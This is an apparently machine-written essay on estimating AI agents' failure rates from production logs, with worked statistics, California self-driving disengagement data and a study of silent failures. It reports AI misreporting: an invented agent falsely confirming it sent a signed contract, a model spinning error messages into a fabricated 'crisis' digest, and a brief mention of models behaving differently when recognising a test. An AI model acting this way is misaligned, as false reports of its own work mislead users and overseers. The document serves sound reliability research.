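# Measuring an AI system's reliability from its own production logs

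## What production logs record and how a system comes to measure itself

A production log is an AI system's record of its real work after an organisation puts it into service. It includes the inputs the system received, the steps it took, the software tools it called, its outputs, any errors, and the moments when a person stepped in. Operators, the people or organisations that run these systems and hold their logs, have long read logs to find out why something broke. Increasingly, they also use them to estimate how often the system fails. The operator's own staff, the AI model that did the work, or both often make this estimate.

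### What a log contains

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) count any record that comes from using an AI system as a log. They list the model's inputs (user messages, instructions), its outputs (answers, intermediate reasoning, tool requests), responses from its environment (search results, replies from other programs) and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The same file may also contain scores from earlier grading.

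In an invented example, an office uses an AI agent, a language model that works through a task step by step and chooses which tools to call. An employee asks it to send the signed contract to a customer named Hall. The log of the run has five entries.

| Time | Event | Content of the entry | Error field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | Send the signed contract to Hall | empty |
| 09:14:05 | File search | Query "Hall contract"; one match, Contract_Hall_final.pdf | empty |
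| 09:14:09 | Email | Attachment Contract_Hall_final.pdf; recipient Hall; mail server accepts the message | empty |
| 09:14:11 | Final message | Confirmation to the employee that the signed contract is on its way | empty |
| 09:14:11 | End of run | Agent version 2.3; finish reason "stop"; duration 9 seconds | empty |

Contract_Hall_final.pdf is an unsigned draft. The signed copy is in the same folder under the name Scan_0412.pdf, which the search could not match. The log records the search and the email accurately. Only the confirmation is false, and no other entry contradicts it.

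The empty error fields are normal for a log of this kind. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard for such records, has fields for the agent's version, the model, the conversation and the reason the model stopped generating text. It requires an error type only when an operation ends in an error, and sending the wrong file causes no error on the mail server. The finish reason "stop" means that the model reached the end of its text, whether or not the text was true. The standard also makes the chat history optional. If the office had left that option off, nobody could later tell from the log that the employee had asked for the signed version.

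Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask for a fuller log that links each task and system configuration to the information retrieved, the permissions checked, the human interventions, the effects outside the system and the recovery. In the Hall case, the effect outside the system is a customer's confusion. The customer's reply reaches the employee's inbox two days later but is never logged. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that current logs mainly record system events, while many serious failures come from breakdowns in coordination between people and the system over who does the work, who checks it and who corrects mistakes.

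The EU AI Act will make logs more common. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, starting in December 2027 for some categories and August 2028 for the rest. For most of these systems, it lists purposes the logs must serve, such as spotting risks and monitoring after sale, but doesn't specify the exact fields.

### Reliability, and why an average score does not give it

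Reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition is much older than AI agents. In the short NASA guide *Reliability*, Adams breaks it into four parts (a probability, an intended function, a time and a set of conditions) and treats a reliability statement as incomplete without all four. The time can be a count of uses instead of hours. For a car starter it is a number of starts, and for an office agent it could be a day's worth of requests.

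A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It usually yields one average, the share of tasks the system got right. This average doesn't specify a period of operation, reflects only the test's conditions, and hides how failures are distributed. Adams gives an example from manufacturing in which two products both last 100 hours on average, and a customer needs one to run for 10 hours. If the first has exponentially distributed lifetimes, its reliability over those 10 hours is e^(−10/100), or 0.905. If the second has normally distributed lifetimes with a standard deviation of 40 hours, its reliability is 0.988. Despite having the same average lifetime, the first product is about eight times as likely to fail within those 10 hours.

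Two agents with the same benchmark score can fail at different rates in use. Suppose both score 90% on a benchmark with ten equally common kinds of task. Agent A always succeeds at nine kinds and always fails at the tenth, while agent B has a one in ten chance of failing any task. An office that sends 20 requests a day, none of them of the tenth kind, will never see A fail, but B will get through a whole day without a failure only 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the office's work includes the tenth kind every day, A will fail every day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about mean success rates in general in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and add that an average counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted file.

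Some researchers therefore define reliability more strictly. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the term only for results across repeated attempts under fixed conditions, not for a single benchmark pass. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* applies the same principle to a benchmark of 544 easy questions, which a model should answer correctly every time, even when they are varied slightly. Google reports that leading models have made significant progress on the benchmark over the past six months, and is asking the public for more everyday questions that these models still get wrong.

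Repeated testing shows how steady a system is, which an average does not, but only under the tester's conditions. An office has its own conditions, such as badly named files, employees who phrase things oddly, and a mail server that times out on Mondays, and these change over time. Pan and colleagues treat reliability evidence as valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same, so a new model, tool or document collection calls for new evidence.

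### Recorded, lived and modelled failure rates

Three different numbers go by the name "failure rate", and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

The recorded failure rate is the number of failures marked in the log or by its grader, divided by the exposure. A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a logged run was a failure. Exposure is the amount of work during which a failure could have occurred, counted in tasks, tool calls, hours or miles. The lived failure rate is the rate at which the system actually failed in operation. Nobody observes it directly, and the recorded rate is only an estimate of it. The modelled failure rate is a prediction from tests, simulation or calculation.

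Suppose the office agent handles 1,000 requests in a month. The log marks 8 of them as failures because an error occurred. In 2 of those 8, the mail server timed out, but the agent tried again and the right file arrived, so only 6 were real failures. Another 30 runs ended like the Hall contract, with the wrong file or the wrong recipient and no error. The lived count, which includes every failure the office experienced, is therefore 36. Before launch, the operator had also tested the agent on 500 simulated requests, of which 10 failed.

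| Rate | Failures / exposure | Failure rate | Chance of 20 requests in a row without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 8 / 1,000 | 0.8% | 85% |
| Lived | 36 / 1,000 | 3.6% | 48% |
| Modelled | 10 / 500 | 2.0% | 67% |

The last column turns each rate into a reliability, the chance that all 20 of a day's requests succeed, by raising the chance of success on one request to the 20th power. This assumes that failures are independent. Real failures often aren't, since a bad folder spoils every request that touches it, so the column is only a rough guide, but it is the one the office cares about. The recorded rate implies that a day of 20 requests normally passes without trouble, when the actual chance of such a day is slightly below 50%.

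The Hall run explains the differences fairly well. It adds nothing to the recorded count and one to the lived count. It could not have happened in the simulation, because whoever built the simulated folders gave every contract a sensible name. The two harmless time-outs have the opposite effect. If an agent had enough time-outs and recovered each time, its recorded rate could exceed its lived rate, so the recorded rate is not a safe minimum.

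OpenAI has compared modelled and observed rates of undesired behaviour for its own models. To get the modelled rate, it takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's answer, has a candidate model write a new one, and counts undesired behaviour in the results. After release, it can repeat the count on real traffic to get the observed rate. The observed rate is still a recorded rate in the sense used here, because it includes only failures that a person or an automated system has recognised.

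### How a system comes to measure itself

An evaluation is self-referential when the system being measured, its model or its operator also supplies the record, the verdicts or the analysis. This happens in three ways, which can occur together.

In the most familiar arrangement, the operator analyses its own system. There are decent reasons for this, since logs are full of private conversations and trade secrets, and the operator knows better than anyone what the entries mean. But the operator also decides what counts as a failure, which months to include and whether to publish. If the office's supplier defines a failure as "a run that ended in an error", it can advertise a success rate close to 99% without saying anything false.

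Sometimes the system's own status messages are the only record. Even an outsider with full access and no stake in the answer would read the same five entries about Hall and also conclude that the task succeeded. To do better, the outsider would need evidence from another source, such as the customer's reply or the attachment itself.

Lastly, the system's model may grade the runs or write the analysis. Reading thousands of logs by hand is slow, so evaluators commonly use a language model, which Dubois and colleagues call a scanner and others call a judge or autograder. If the office uses the agent's own model for this, the model that took "final" in a file name to mean "signed" may well make the same assumption when it marks the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) responds to the objection that model judges reintroduce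 the original problems by arguing that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent grader, because looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That seems right for failures that a careful reader could find in the transcript, but it doesn't help with the Hall contract, because the transcript contains no trace of Scan_0412.pdf.

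*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) combines several of these arrangements. It studies 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed, owns and operates. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu and Claude also sorted the incidents into classes, with no independent annotators. All 22 were silent failures, which raise no usable error signal, so the system's own indicators would have shown no failures while the incidents lasted. The assistant itself runs on other models, of the Qwen3 class, so Claude was judging software it had helped to write, but not its own answers. Wu discloses these overlapping roles, which do not make the findings wrong, and has published the incident reports for readers to check.

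### Why use production logs at all

Production logs leave much room for error, but they record real users' work, which controlled tests only approximate. The website Ftrain quotes Anthropic contrasting its own usage data with the evaluations of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic says the evaluations capture what a model can do in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, while the usage data include the model stopping to ask questions and users interrupting it. Logs also include tasks that no test designer would have thought of. Real work has consequences that leave evidence outside the log, such as a reply from Hall, whereas a simulated customer replies only if somebody programmed it to.

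Logs also cover more runs than tests usually do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. This scale matters most for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 500 runs has a 95% chance of missing it, while 400,000 runs should contain about 40 instances, though someone still has to recognise them.

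Many systems have no good test. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed teams that run agents in real organisations. They found that 75% used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in use. Where a benchmark does exist, its pass or fail results don't record the actions that led to them, so Kirgis and colleagues want log analysis to support any such score.

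A reliability figure taken from a log can be misleading for several reasons. Two analysts who define failure differently, or count the work in different units, will get different rates from the same file. Silent failures are left out of the count. A selection effect arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases the claim is about. For example, employees may stop giving the agent the jobs it does badly, which changes the task mix, the proportions of different kinds and difficulties of work. A grader can pass bad runs and fail good ones, and measuring how often this happens requires reference labels, which are verdicts from careful independent review. A forecast can be wrong because the model recognised the test as a test and behaved differently in it. If the operator uses the logged failures to repair the system and then scores it on the same log, the improvement may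 not carry over to new work. An operator with a financial interest in the result can also choose the most favourable definition, period or grader, usually knowing that nobody outside has seen the log.

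## Defining a failure, counting the work and calculating a rate

To get a failure rate from a log, the operator writes down what counts as a failure, chooses the unit of exposure, specifies the system version and the conditions, counts the failures and the units, and then works out how much chance could have changed the result. The order matters because someone who has already seen the counts knows which definition gives the lowest rate and may have a reason to prefer it.

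### Writing the failure definition

For the office agent, a workable definition might be that a run fails if the agent sends the wrong document, writes to the wrong person, takes an action the employee did not authorise, or reports work it has not done. The Hall run fails on two of these grounds. A time-out followed by a successful retry does not count as a failure. Two people who apply the definition to the same run should reach the same verdict. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work before anyone uses it to count failures.

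Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. An agent that finds the right contract by opening a folder it has no permission to read has failed. They also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. This rule is hard to apply to a log of thousands of runs because someone has to check every step. They also warn that a model's written reasoning can be a justification written afterward. The rule seems most worth the effort where the reasoning leads straight to an action, such as a payment.

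Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent detects that it lacks information and stops or asks a person. This is sensible, but an agent that handed every request back to the employee would then have a failure rate of zero. The operator should therefore publish both the failure rate and the share of requests handed back.

Failures also differ in severity. Sending a draft to the right customer is a nuisance, but sending a contract to the customer's competitor could lead to a lawsuit. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's constraints at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. With those weights, four minor violations count as much as one severe one, which few offices would accept. Counting each severity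 class separately avoids this problem.

### Choosing the unit and fixing the conditions

In the previous section, the office agent had 36 real failures in 1,000 requests, or 3.6%. If it makes an average of four tool calls per request, its failure rate per tool call is 0.9%. If a new version makes eight calls per request and still fails 36 times, the rate per call halves to 0.45%, but the office is no better off. Requests are the natural unit here because a request is what the employee needs done. Tool calls are a better unit for questions about one tool, such as how often the mail server times out, and hours are better for an agent that watches an inbox all day without separate tasks.

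Retries also need a counting rule. Suppose 10 of 100 requests fail at first and succeed when the employee asks again. The failure rate is 9.1% if every attempt counts (10 of 110), but zero if only requests count and the definition allows a second try. Exposure should also exclude work in which the failure could not have happened. If only 400 of the 1,000 requests involved an email, the denominator for the rate of wrong recipients is 400.

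A failure rate also depends on the system's version and the conditions it runs under. If the operator replaced version 2.3 with version 2.4 during the month, the 36 failures might include 30 in 700 requests for version 2.3 (4.3%) and 6 in 300 for version 2.4 (2.0%). The pooled 3.6% describes neither version, and only the 2.0% is relevant to next month. The same applies to any other material change in the conditions, including one the system makes to itself. Pan and colleagues propose tying every published rate to a versioned measurement specification, so that readers can tell which configuration, tasks and judge produced it.

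Collections of incident reports lack this denominator. Suppose a public registry holds 40 reports about one agent and 10 about another. The first agent may be four times as dangerous, it may do a hundred times as much work, or its users may be more likely to report problems. We can't tell which from the reports alone. They are still useful for finding causes. For example, ten reports of agents mailing drafts are a good reason to check how an agent identifies a signed copy. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes but not to calculate rates. They would like a shared repository that records each failure with its exposure and system version. No such repository exists yet for AI agents.

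### One log, three failure rates

An invented log shows how much rests on the definition. It covers 10,000 runs of one version of an agent. In 120 of them, the software recorded an error. In another 80, a person corrected the output. In 300 more, the user abandoned the run before it finished. No run appears in two groups. (In a real log, many would, and the operator would have to count each run once.)

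| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 120 | 1.2% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Errors and corrections | 200 | 2.0% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Errors, corrections and abandoned runs | 500 | 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The 1.2% figure is consistent because software sets the error flag by the same rule on every run, at no cost and without human judgment. That makes it useful for spotting a sudden change from one week to the next. But it includes time-outs that did no harm and leaves out every run like Hall's.

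A correction is better evidence, because a person who knew what the task required looked at the output and changed it. Some of the 80 corrections will be matters of taste, such as a friendlier greeting. The denominator for the correction rate is the number of outputs people checked, because only those could be corrected. If people checked only 4,000 of the 10,000 outputs, the rate is 2.0% instead of 0.8%.

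Abandoned runs are the most ambiguous. Some users give up because the agent is making no progress, and others because a meeting has started or the half-finished answer was enough. Leaving out all 300 abandoned runs misses real failures, while counting them all as failures includes runs that users left for other reasons. A reviewer can estimate the number of real failures without reading all 300. If 20 of 50 randomly chosen runs were real failures, about 120 of the 300 probably were, and the rate comes to 3.2%.

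2.0% is a better starting point than 1.2% for a claim about whether the agent does its job, and something like 3.2% is better still. The operator should publish all three counts so that readers with a different definition of failure can calculate their own rate. The actual failure rate could be higher than even 5.0%, because none of the groups include wrong outputs that nobody noticed.

The last column gives 95% intervals from the standard formula, which for a rate r in n independent runs is roughly r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The three intervals are far apart, so with 10,000 runs the choice of definition affects the measured rate far more than chance does.

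### What a clean log supports

When the count is zero, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true failure rate is known exactly. If tasks fail independently at a true rate p, the chance that n tasks all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty logs of this length would contain no failures.

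One failure in the 3,000 tasks raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n, or 0.21%. The operator must choose the 3,000 tasks without looking at their outcomes, because a count that starts just after one failure and stops just before the next will always be clean. The tasks must also have succeeded for the log to count as clean. If an empty error field were enough, Hall's run would count as clean too.

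The assumption of independence causes more trouble. Suppose the 3,000 tasks came from 30 customers with 100 tasks each. Tasks from the same customer share things like folder names, templates and the person phrasing the requests. The within-customer correlation, ρ, measures how similar their outcomes are. It is 0 if outcomes from the same customer are no more alike than outcomes from different customers, and 1 if each customer's tasks all succeed or all fail. With m tasks per customer, this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect.

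Even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Dividing 3,000 by 5.95 leaves an effective sample of about 504 tasks, so the bound is 3/504, or about 0.6%, which is six times the bound for independent tasks.

More tasks from the same customers hardly help, because by this formula the effective sample from 30 customers can never exceed 30/0.05, or 600. Adding customers helps much more. For example, 3,000 clean tasks from 300 customers, with ten tasks each, have a design effect of 1.45 and a bound just under 0.15%.

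The 0.6% bound is approximate because the design effect describes variances, and here it is applied to a count of zero. If customers' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common modelling choice, the exact bound is nearer 0.3%, so 0.6% is cautious. The operator also can't estimate the correlation between failures from a log that contains none. They have to estimate it from events that do occur, such as minor errors or an earlier version's failures, and assume that serious failures cluster in the same way.

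### California's disengagement records

Few public records of AI failures include exposure. California's disengagement reports are an exception. For years, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to compile an annual report of their disengagements and the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safe operation requires the test driver to take control immediately. The technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger can initiate one.

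Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in a month as miles × e^(α + βt), where t is the month and α sets the starting level. β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate per mile, so a negative β means the rate is falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Slope per month | Standard error |
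|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo has the most disengagements and the lowest rate. A list of incidents without mileage would have put it last.

The standard errors in the table allow for more variation than the usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so under this model a typical month would differ from the trend by about three. The actual monthly counts had about twice the Poisson variance, an excess called overdispersion. Pan and colleagues corrected for it by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the ratio of the actual variance to the Poisson variance.

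The corrected standard error for Waymo is 0.016, up from the Poisson value of 0.011, so the slope of −0.021 lies 1.3 standard errors below zero instead of 1.9. The Poisson result looks like weak evidence of improvement, but after the correction Pan and colleagues can't distinguish the slope from zero. The corrected 95% interval for the change over 24 months runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. They recommend that a company in Waymo's position keep monitoring and not report progress.

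An earlier analysis of the same events, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), reported progress. It followed individual vehicles and fitted curves to their disengagements. Waymo's curve fell from about 0.1 per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. The newer analysis found a similar change, since its slope of −0.021 amounts to a 40% fall over two years, but the two differ on how much of the fall could be noise. The newer analysis also has weaknesses. It merges all of a company's vehicles, and it enlarges the standard error without explaining the extra variation, which could come from changes in routes or in the fleet. Caution about announcing an improvement at Waymo still seems right, because the evidence for the trend depends on how the analyst treats noisy months.

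Pony AI's improvement remains after the correction, but it too deserves some suspicion. Hong and colleagues point out that all of the company's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two vehicles with very low mileage. That is why its fitted rate starts at about 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and the steep fall that follows may reflect those two cars more than the software.

A deeper problem is that disengagements don't always correspond to failures. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, sometimes purely out of caution. A company can therefore lower its rate by hiring drivers who intervene less often. The rate also misses dangerous driving that nobody reacted to. *Safety Challenges and Analysis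 of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) adds that companies may interpret "disengagement" differently, so some reports may be incomplete. The California DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

The California DMV has described disengagements in two ways. The state's code covers technical failures and takeovers that safety requires, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If two companies had identical cars, the one that followed the second reading would report more disengagements.

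The same document explains that the department dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced regulations on April 28 that replace it with reports of narrower events. For test drives, companies now report takeovers in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The department had also proposed counting hard braking, which it defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This count would not depend on a driver's nerves or a company's interpretation, but it would include some braking that was good driving.

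### Running the same task twice

Most production logs contain each task only once, so they can't show whether the agent would have succeeded on a second attempt. The outcome of a second attempt is often uncertain for current agents. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary business software, includes a task on which repeated runs of the same agent scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the testers reset the software to the same state before each run. *SaaS-Bench* attributes such variation to early differences that compound over many decisions.

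Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model's score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass the researchers picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even when the models' random sampling was turned down to its minimum. If each version of a system is measured only once, an apparent improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

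*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example from Jarmak's own tool, which turns a repository's past code changes into test tasks. One configuration of a coding agent led another by an average of 0.054 across five tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on one of them. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times on the same tasks, and the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had shown the large advantage, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. That task had added 0.060 to the original average, more than the whole lead, so one unlucky run had produced the entire result. Five tasks are too few to show how often this happens.

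An operator can measure run-to-run variation by storing a sample of real tasks and replaying them several times in a copy of the working environment. Rabanser and colleagues summarise such replays with an outcome consistency score, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is each task's success rate. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The two agents from the previous section both scored 90% on a benchmark, but agent A, which always fails at the same kind of task, has a consistency score of 1, while agent B, which fails at random, has a consistency score of 0.64.

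Replays also make comparisons between versions more precise if both versions get the same tasks. Hard tasks tend to lower both scores, and subtracting the scores task by task removes that shared difficulty. If the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6 across tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 37% smaller than with separate sets of tasks. The tasks must be identical, though. Jarmak discarded one planned comparison because one side altered the repository before the agent saw it, while the other used the original.

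Repeating the same tasks costs money, and it reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the agent behaving erratically. Ten replays of 50 office tasks give a good picture of those 50 tasks, but no information about other kinds of request. When the work is varied, it helps to add more tasks.

### Failure rates too low to observe

By the rule of three, an operator needs three million tasks without a failure to support a claimed rate of one failure in a million. At 1,000 requests a month, the office would need 250 years to handle that many.

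Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work on it began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system running continuously or 340 years for a thousand copies. Their original 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that society often requires more reliability from critical software than anyone can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that statistical testing can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

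Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used hypothesis testing to work out how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. To show a rate no higher than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, takes 300 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. California's test vehicles drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, so at that pace they would need about 33 years. A large commercial fleet covers the distance much sooner, but its software changes along the way, and miles driven by an old version count only if the new one is at least as safe.

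The failure rates of several imperfect parts can be multiplied only if the parts fail independently. If an agent sends a wrong file once in 1,000 runs and a second model independently misses a wrong file once in 1,000 checks, the combined rate is one undetected failure in a million runs. If both models take "final" to mean "signed", the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying without evidence of independence, and point to experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Showing that the failures are independent enough would take about as much failure-free operation as testing the whole system.

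A better reply is that the operator already has evidence before the first live task: design reviews, test results and perhaps the record of an earlier version. The operator can use Bayesian statistics to turn this evidence into a prior probability and update it as the system completes runs without failures. Hong and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2019) proposed a conservative Bayesian method for rates of crashes and deaths and illustrated it with the California data.

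Prior evidence can reduce the number of clean tasks an operator needs. For example, an operator might want to claim a failure rate of at most 0.1% and already be 90% confident, from prior evidence, that the rate is no higher than 0.01%. A simplified, conservative calculation places the whole 90% at exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%, where ruling it out takes the most clean tasks. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and n clean tasks multiply them by about e^(0.0009n). After 830 clean tasks, the operator can be 95% confident. The rule of three requires 3,000, although its 95% means something slightly different. With a prior confidence of only 50%, the same calculation requires about 3,270 tasks, so prior evidence that weak doesn't reduce the number needed.

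The saving depends on where the 90% came from. The calculation assumes that the prior evidence applies to the current version and the office's real conditions, that it didn't come from the same log, and that the tasks are independent. A 90% taken from simulated tests may not apply to the office's real conditions if, for example, every simulated contract had a sensible name and the real ones don't.

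For extremely low failure rates, confidence has to come almost entirely from the prior. Suppose the operator is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in ten billion hours, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in a billion. Reaching 95% confidence in that claim takes about 830 million hours without a failure. A hundred copies running for a year without a failure provide 876,000 hours, which raise the confidence from 90% to 90.01%. A single failure during that year would lower it to below 50%.

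## Finding the failures that the log shows as successes

Every failure rate so far has started from a count of logged failures, which leaves out silent ones. The office agent's log recorded 30 silent failures as successes in a month, including the unsigned contract that went to Hall. An operator who wants to know the lived failure rate has to find these failures, or at least estimate how many there are.

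### How an error disappears

An error can pass through many layers of software before anyone sees it, and any of them can lose it. Programmers often make a layer catch errors and carry on, so that one bad item doesn't stop a whole job. The personal assistant that Wu studied had a daily audit that ran hundreds of checks and counted those with the status "fail". A check that crashed got the status "error" instead, so the audit left it out and reported that every rule held. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a similar problem in their tests of agent memory at IBM. A model rejected one of the test program's settings with an error message, the program discarded the message, and every task ended after a single model call, but the log still looked plausible.

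In other cases the system reports an error but loses its cause. Wu's assistant failed to produce its evening digest two days in a row, and the alert read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The digest failed because daytime jobs had used up a free quota with the backup model provider. The provider's reply included this explanation, but three programs in turn passed on only part of what they received, so the alert didn't help Wu fix the problem.

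A language model can also turn an error into plausible text, which Wu calls a "fail-plausible" failure. In the main example, a nightly job looked for patterns in about 290 notes. A malformed character in some text from the web cut a request short, and the receiving program rejected it with an error message. The job printed error messages to the same output stream as its results, so the messages landed in the file where the next step expected findings. That step was a language model instructed to look for signals across different fields. It turned a file full of "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), which the assistant sent to the user as a routine digest. There was no crisis, but no alarm went off because every program in the chain had finished normally. The most important part of the repair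 was a redirection operator that sent error messages to a separate stream.

Sometimes a fault also keeps diagnostic tools from detecting it. The assistant's backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because macOS doesn't give scheduled jobs full access to the disk by default. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic programs, so they returned empty results, which the assistant's records listed as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's log.

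Work that never starts is especially hard to find in a log. One of the assistant's analysis jobs had passed its tests and was on the list of jobs, but nobody had added it to the schedule, so it never ran and left no entries. At IBM, one code path never saved the lessons the agent was supposed to learn from past tasks. A 50-task evaluation then found that memory made no significant difference, but the memory held only its initial contents.

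### Eight weeks of silent failures in one assistant

Wu collected all 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026 that reached the live system, continued for a time while all automatic indicators looked healthy, and later received a full written investigation. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Its 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks of its setup and behaviour were supposed to protect it.

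| How the failure stayed hidden | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the development computer | 1 |
| The code assumed something false about its surroundings | 4 |
| Software swallowed the error or lost its cause | 5 |
| A model or a fallback program turned bad input into plausible output | 4 |
| Someone skipped an operating step, or a diagnostic tool gave false reassurance | 8 |

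The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant happened to save a note about a finished task in a file that its own software reserved for a special purpose. From then on, the model answered every message with a fixed acknowledgement, which another program deleted before it could reach the user. The longest silences came from untested boundaries between simple parts, such as the one between the backup job and the operating system.

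According to Wu, people found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or an analysis never arrived. The tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents, and some of them weren't testing anything. The code for 67 checks was in a field with the wrong name, so for months the audit ran blank instructions instead and recorded 67 passes.

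Wu also checked whether the audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught them. It could have fully caught none of them, though it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. With the checks Wu added after each incident, the audit could at least partly block a recurrence of 13 of the 15. Wu concludes that audits prevent old failures from returning but don't predict new ones.

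The 0 of 15 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the true prevention rate were 18%, 15 misses in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). A bigger problem is that incidents qualified for the study only if the automatic indicators had stayed green, so anything the audit caught straight away never became a silent incident. Even a very good audit would score close to zero on cases chosen this way. Wu acknowledges this about the unit tests, but it applies to the audit too. The 13 of 15 figure is a judgement by the team that wrote the new checks, and it covers a period too short for many recurrences.

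The 70% is a rough estimate that depends on how closely somebody reads the output. Wu set aside half an hour a week to look at the assistant's output as a user would, and warns that the share may reflect an unusually attentive operator. If people had only skimmed the output, the same failures might have lasted longer or never entered the study. The study also omits failures that were still silent when it closed, so some may have stayed silent for longer than the 60-day maximum it recorded.

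Claude was Wu's collaborator and co-writer, which matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone can recompute the dates and the number of checks from the public repository. Choosing a "true" cause for each incident takes judgement, and another team might have sorted several incidents differently. I would put the least weight on the paper's remark that one person could produce so many tests and reports only with such a collaborator, since Claude drafted it.

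The paper also describes the collaboration's faults. In one chain of incidents, the team applied five successive fixes to a problem that copying one file would have solved.

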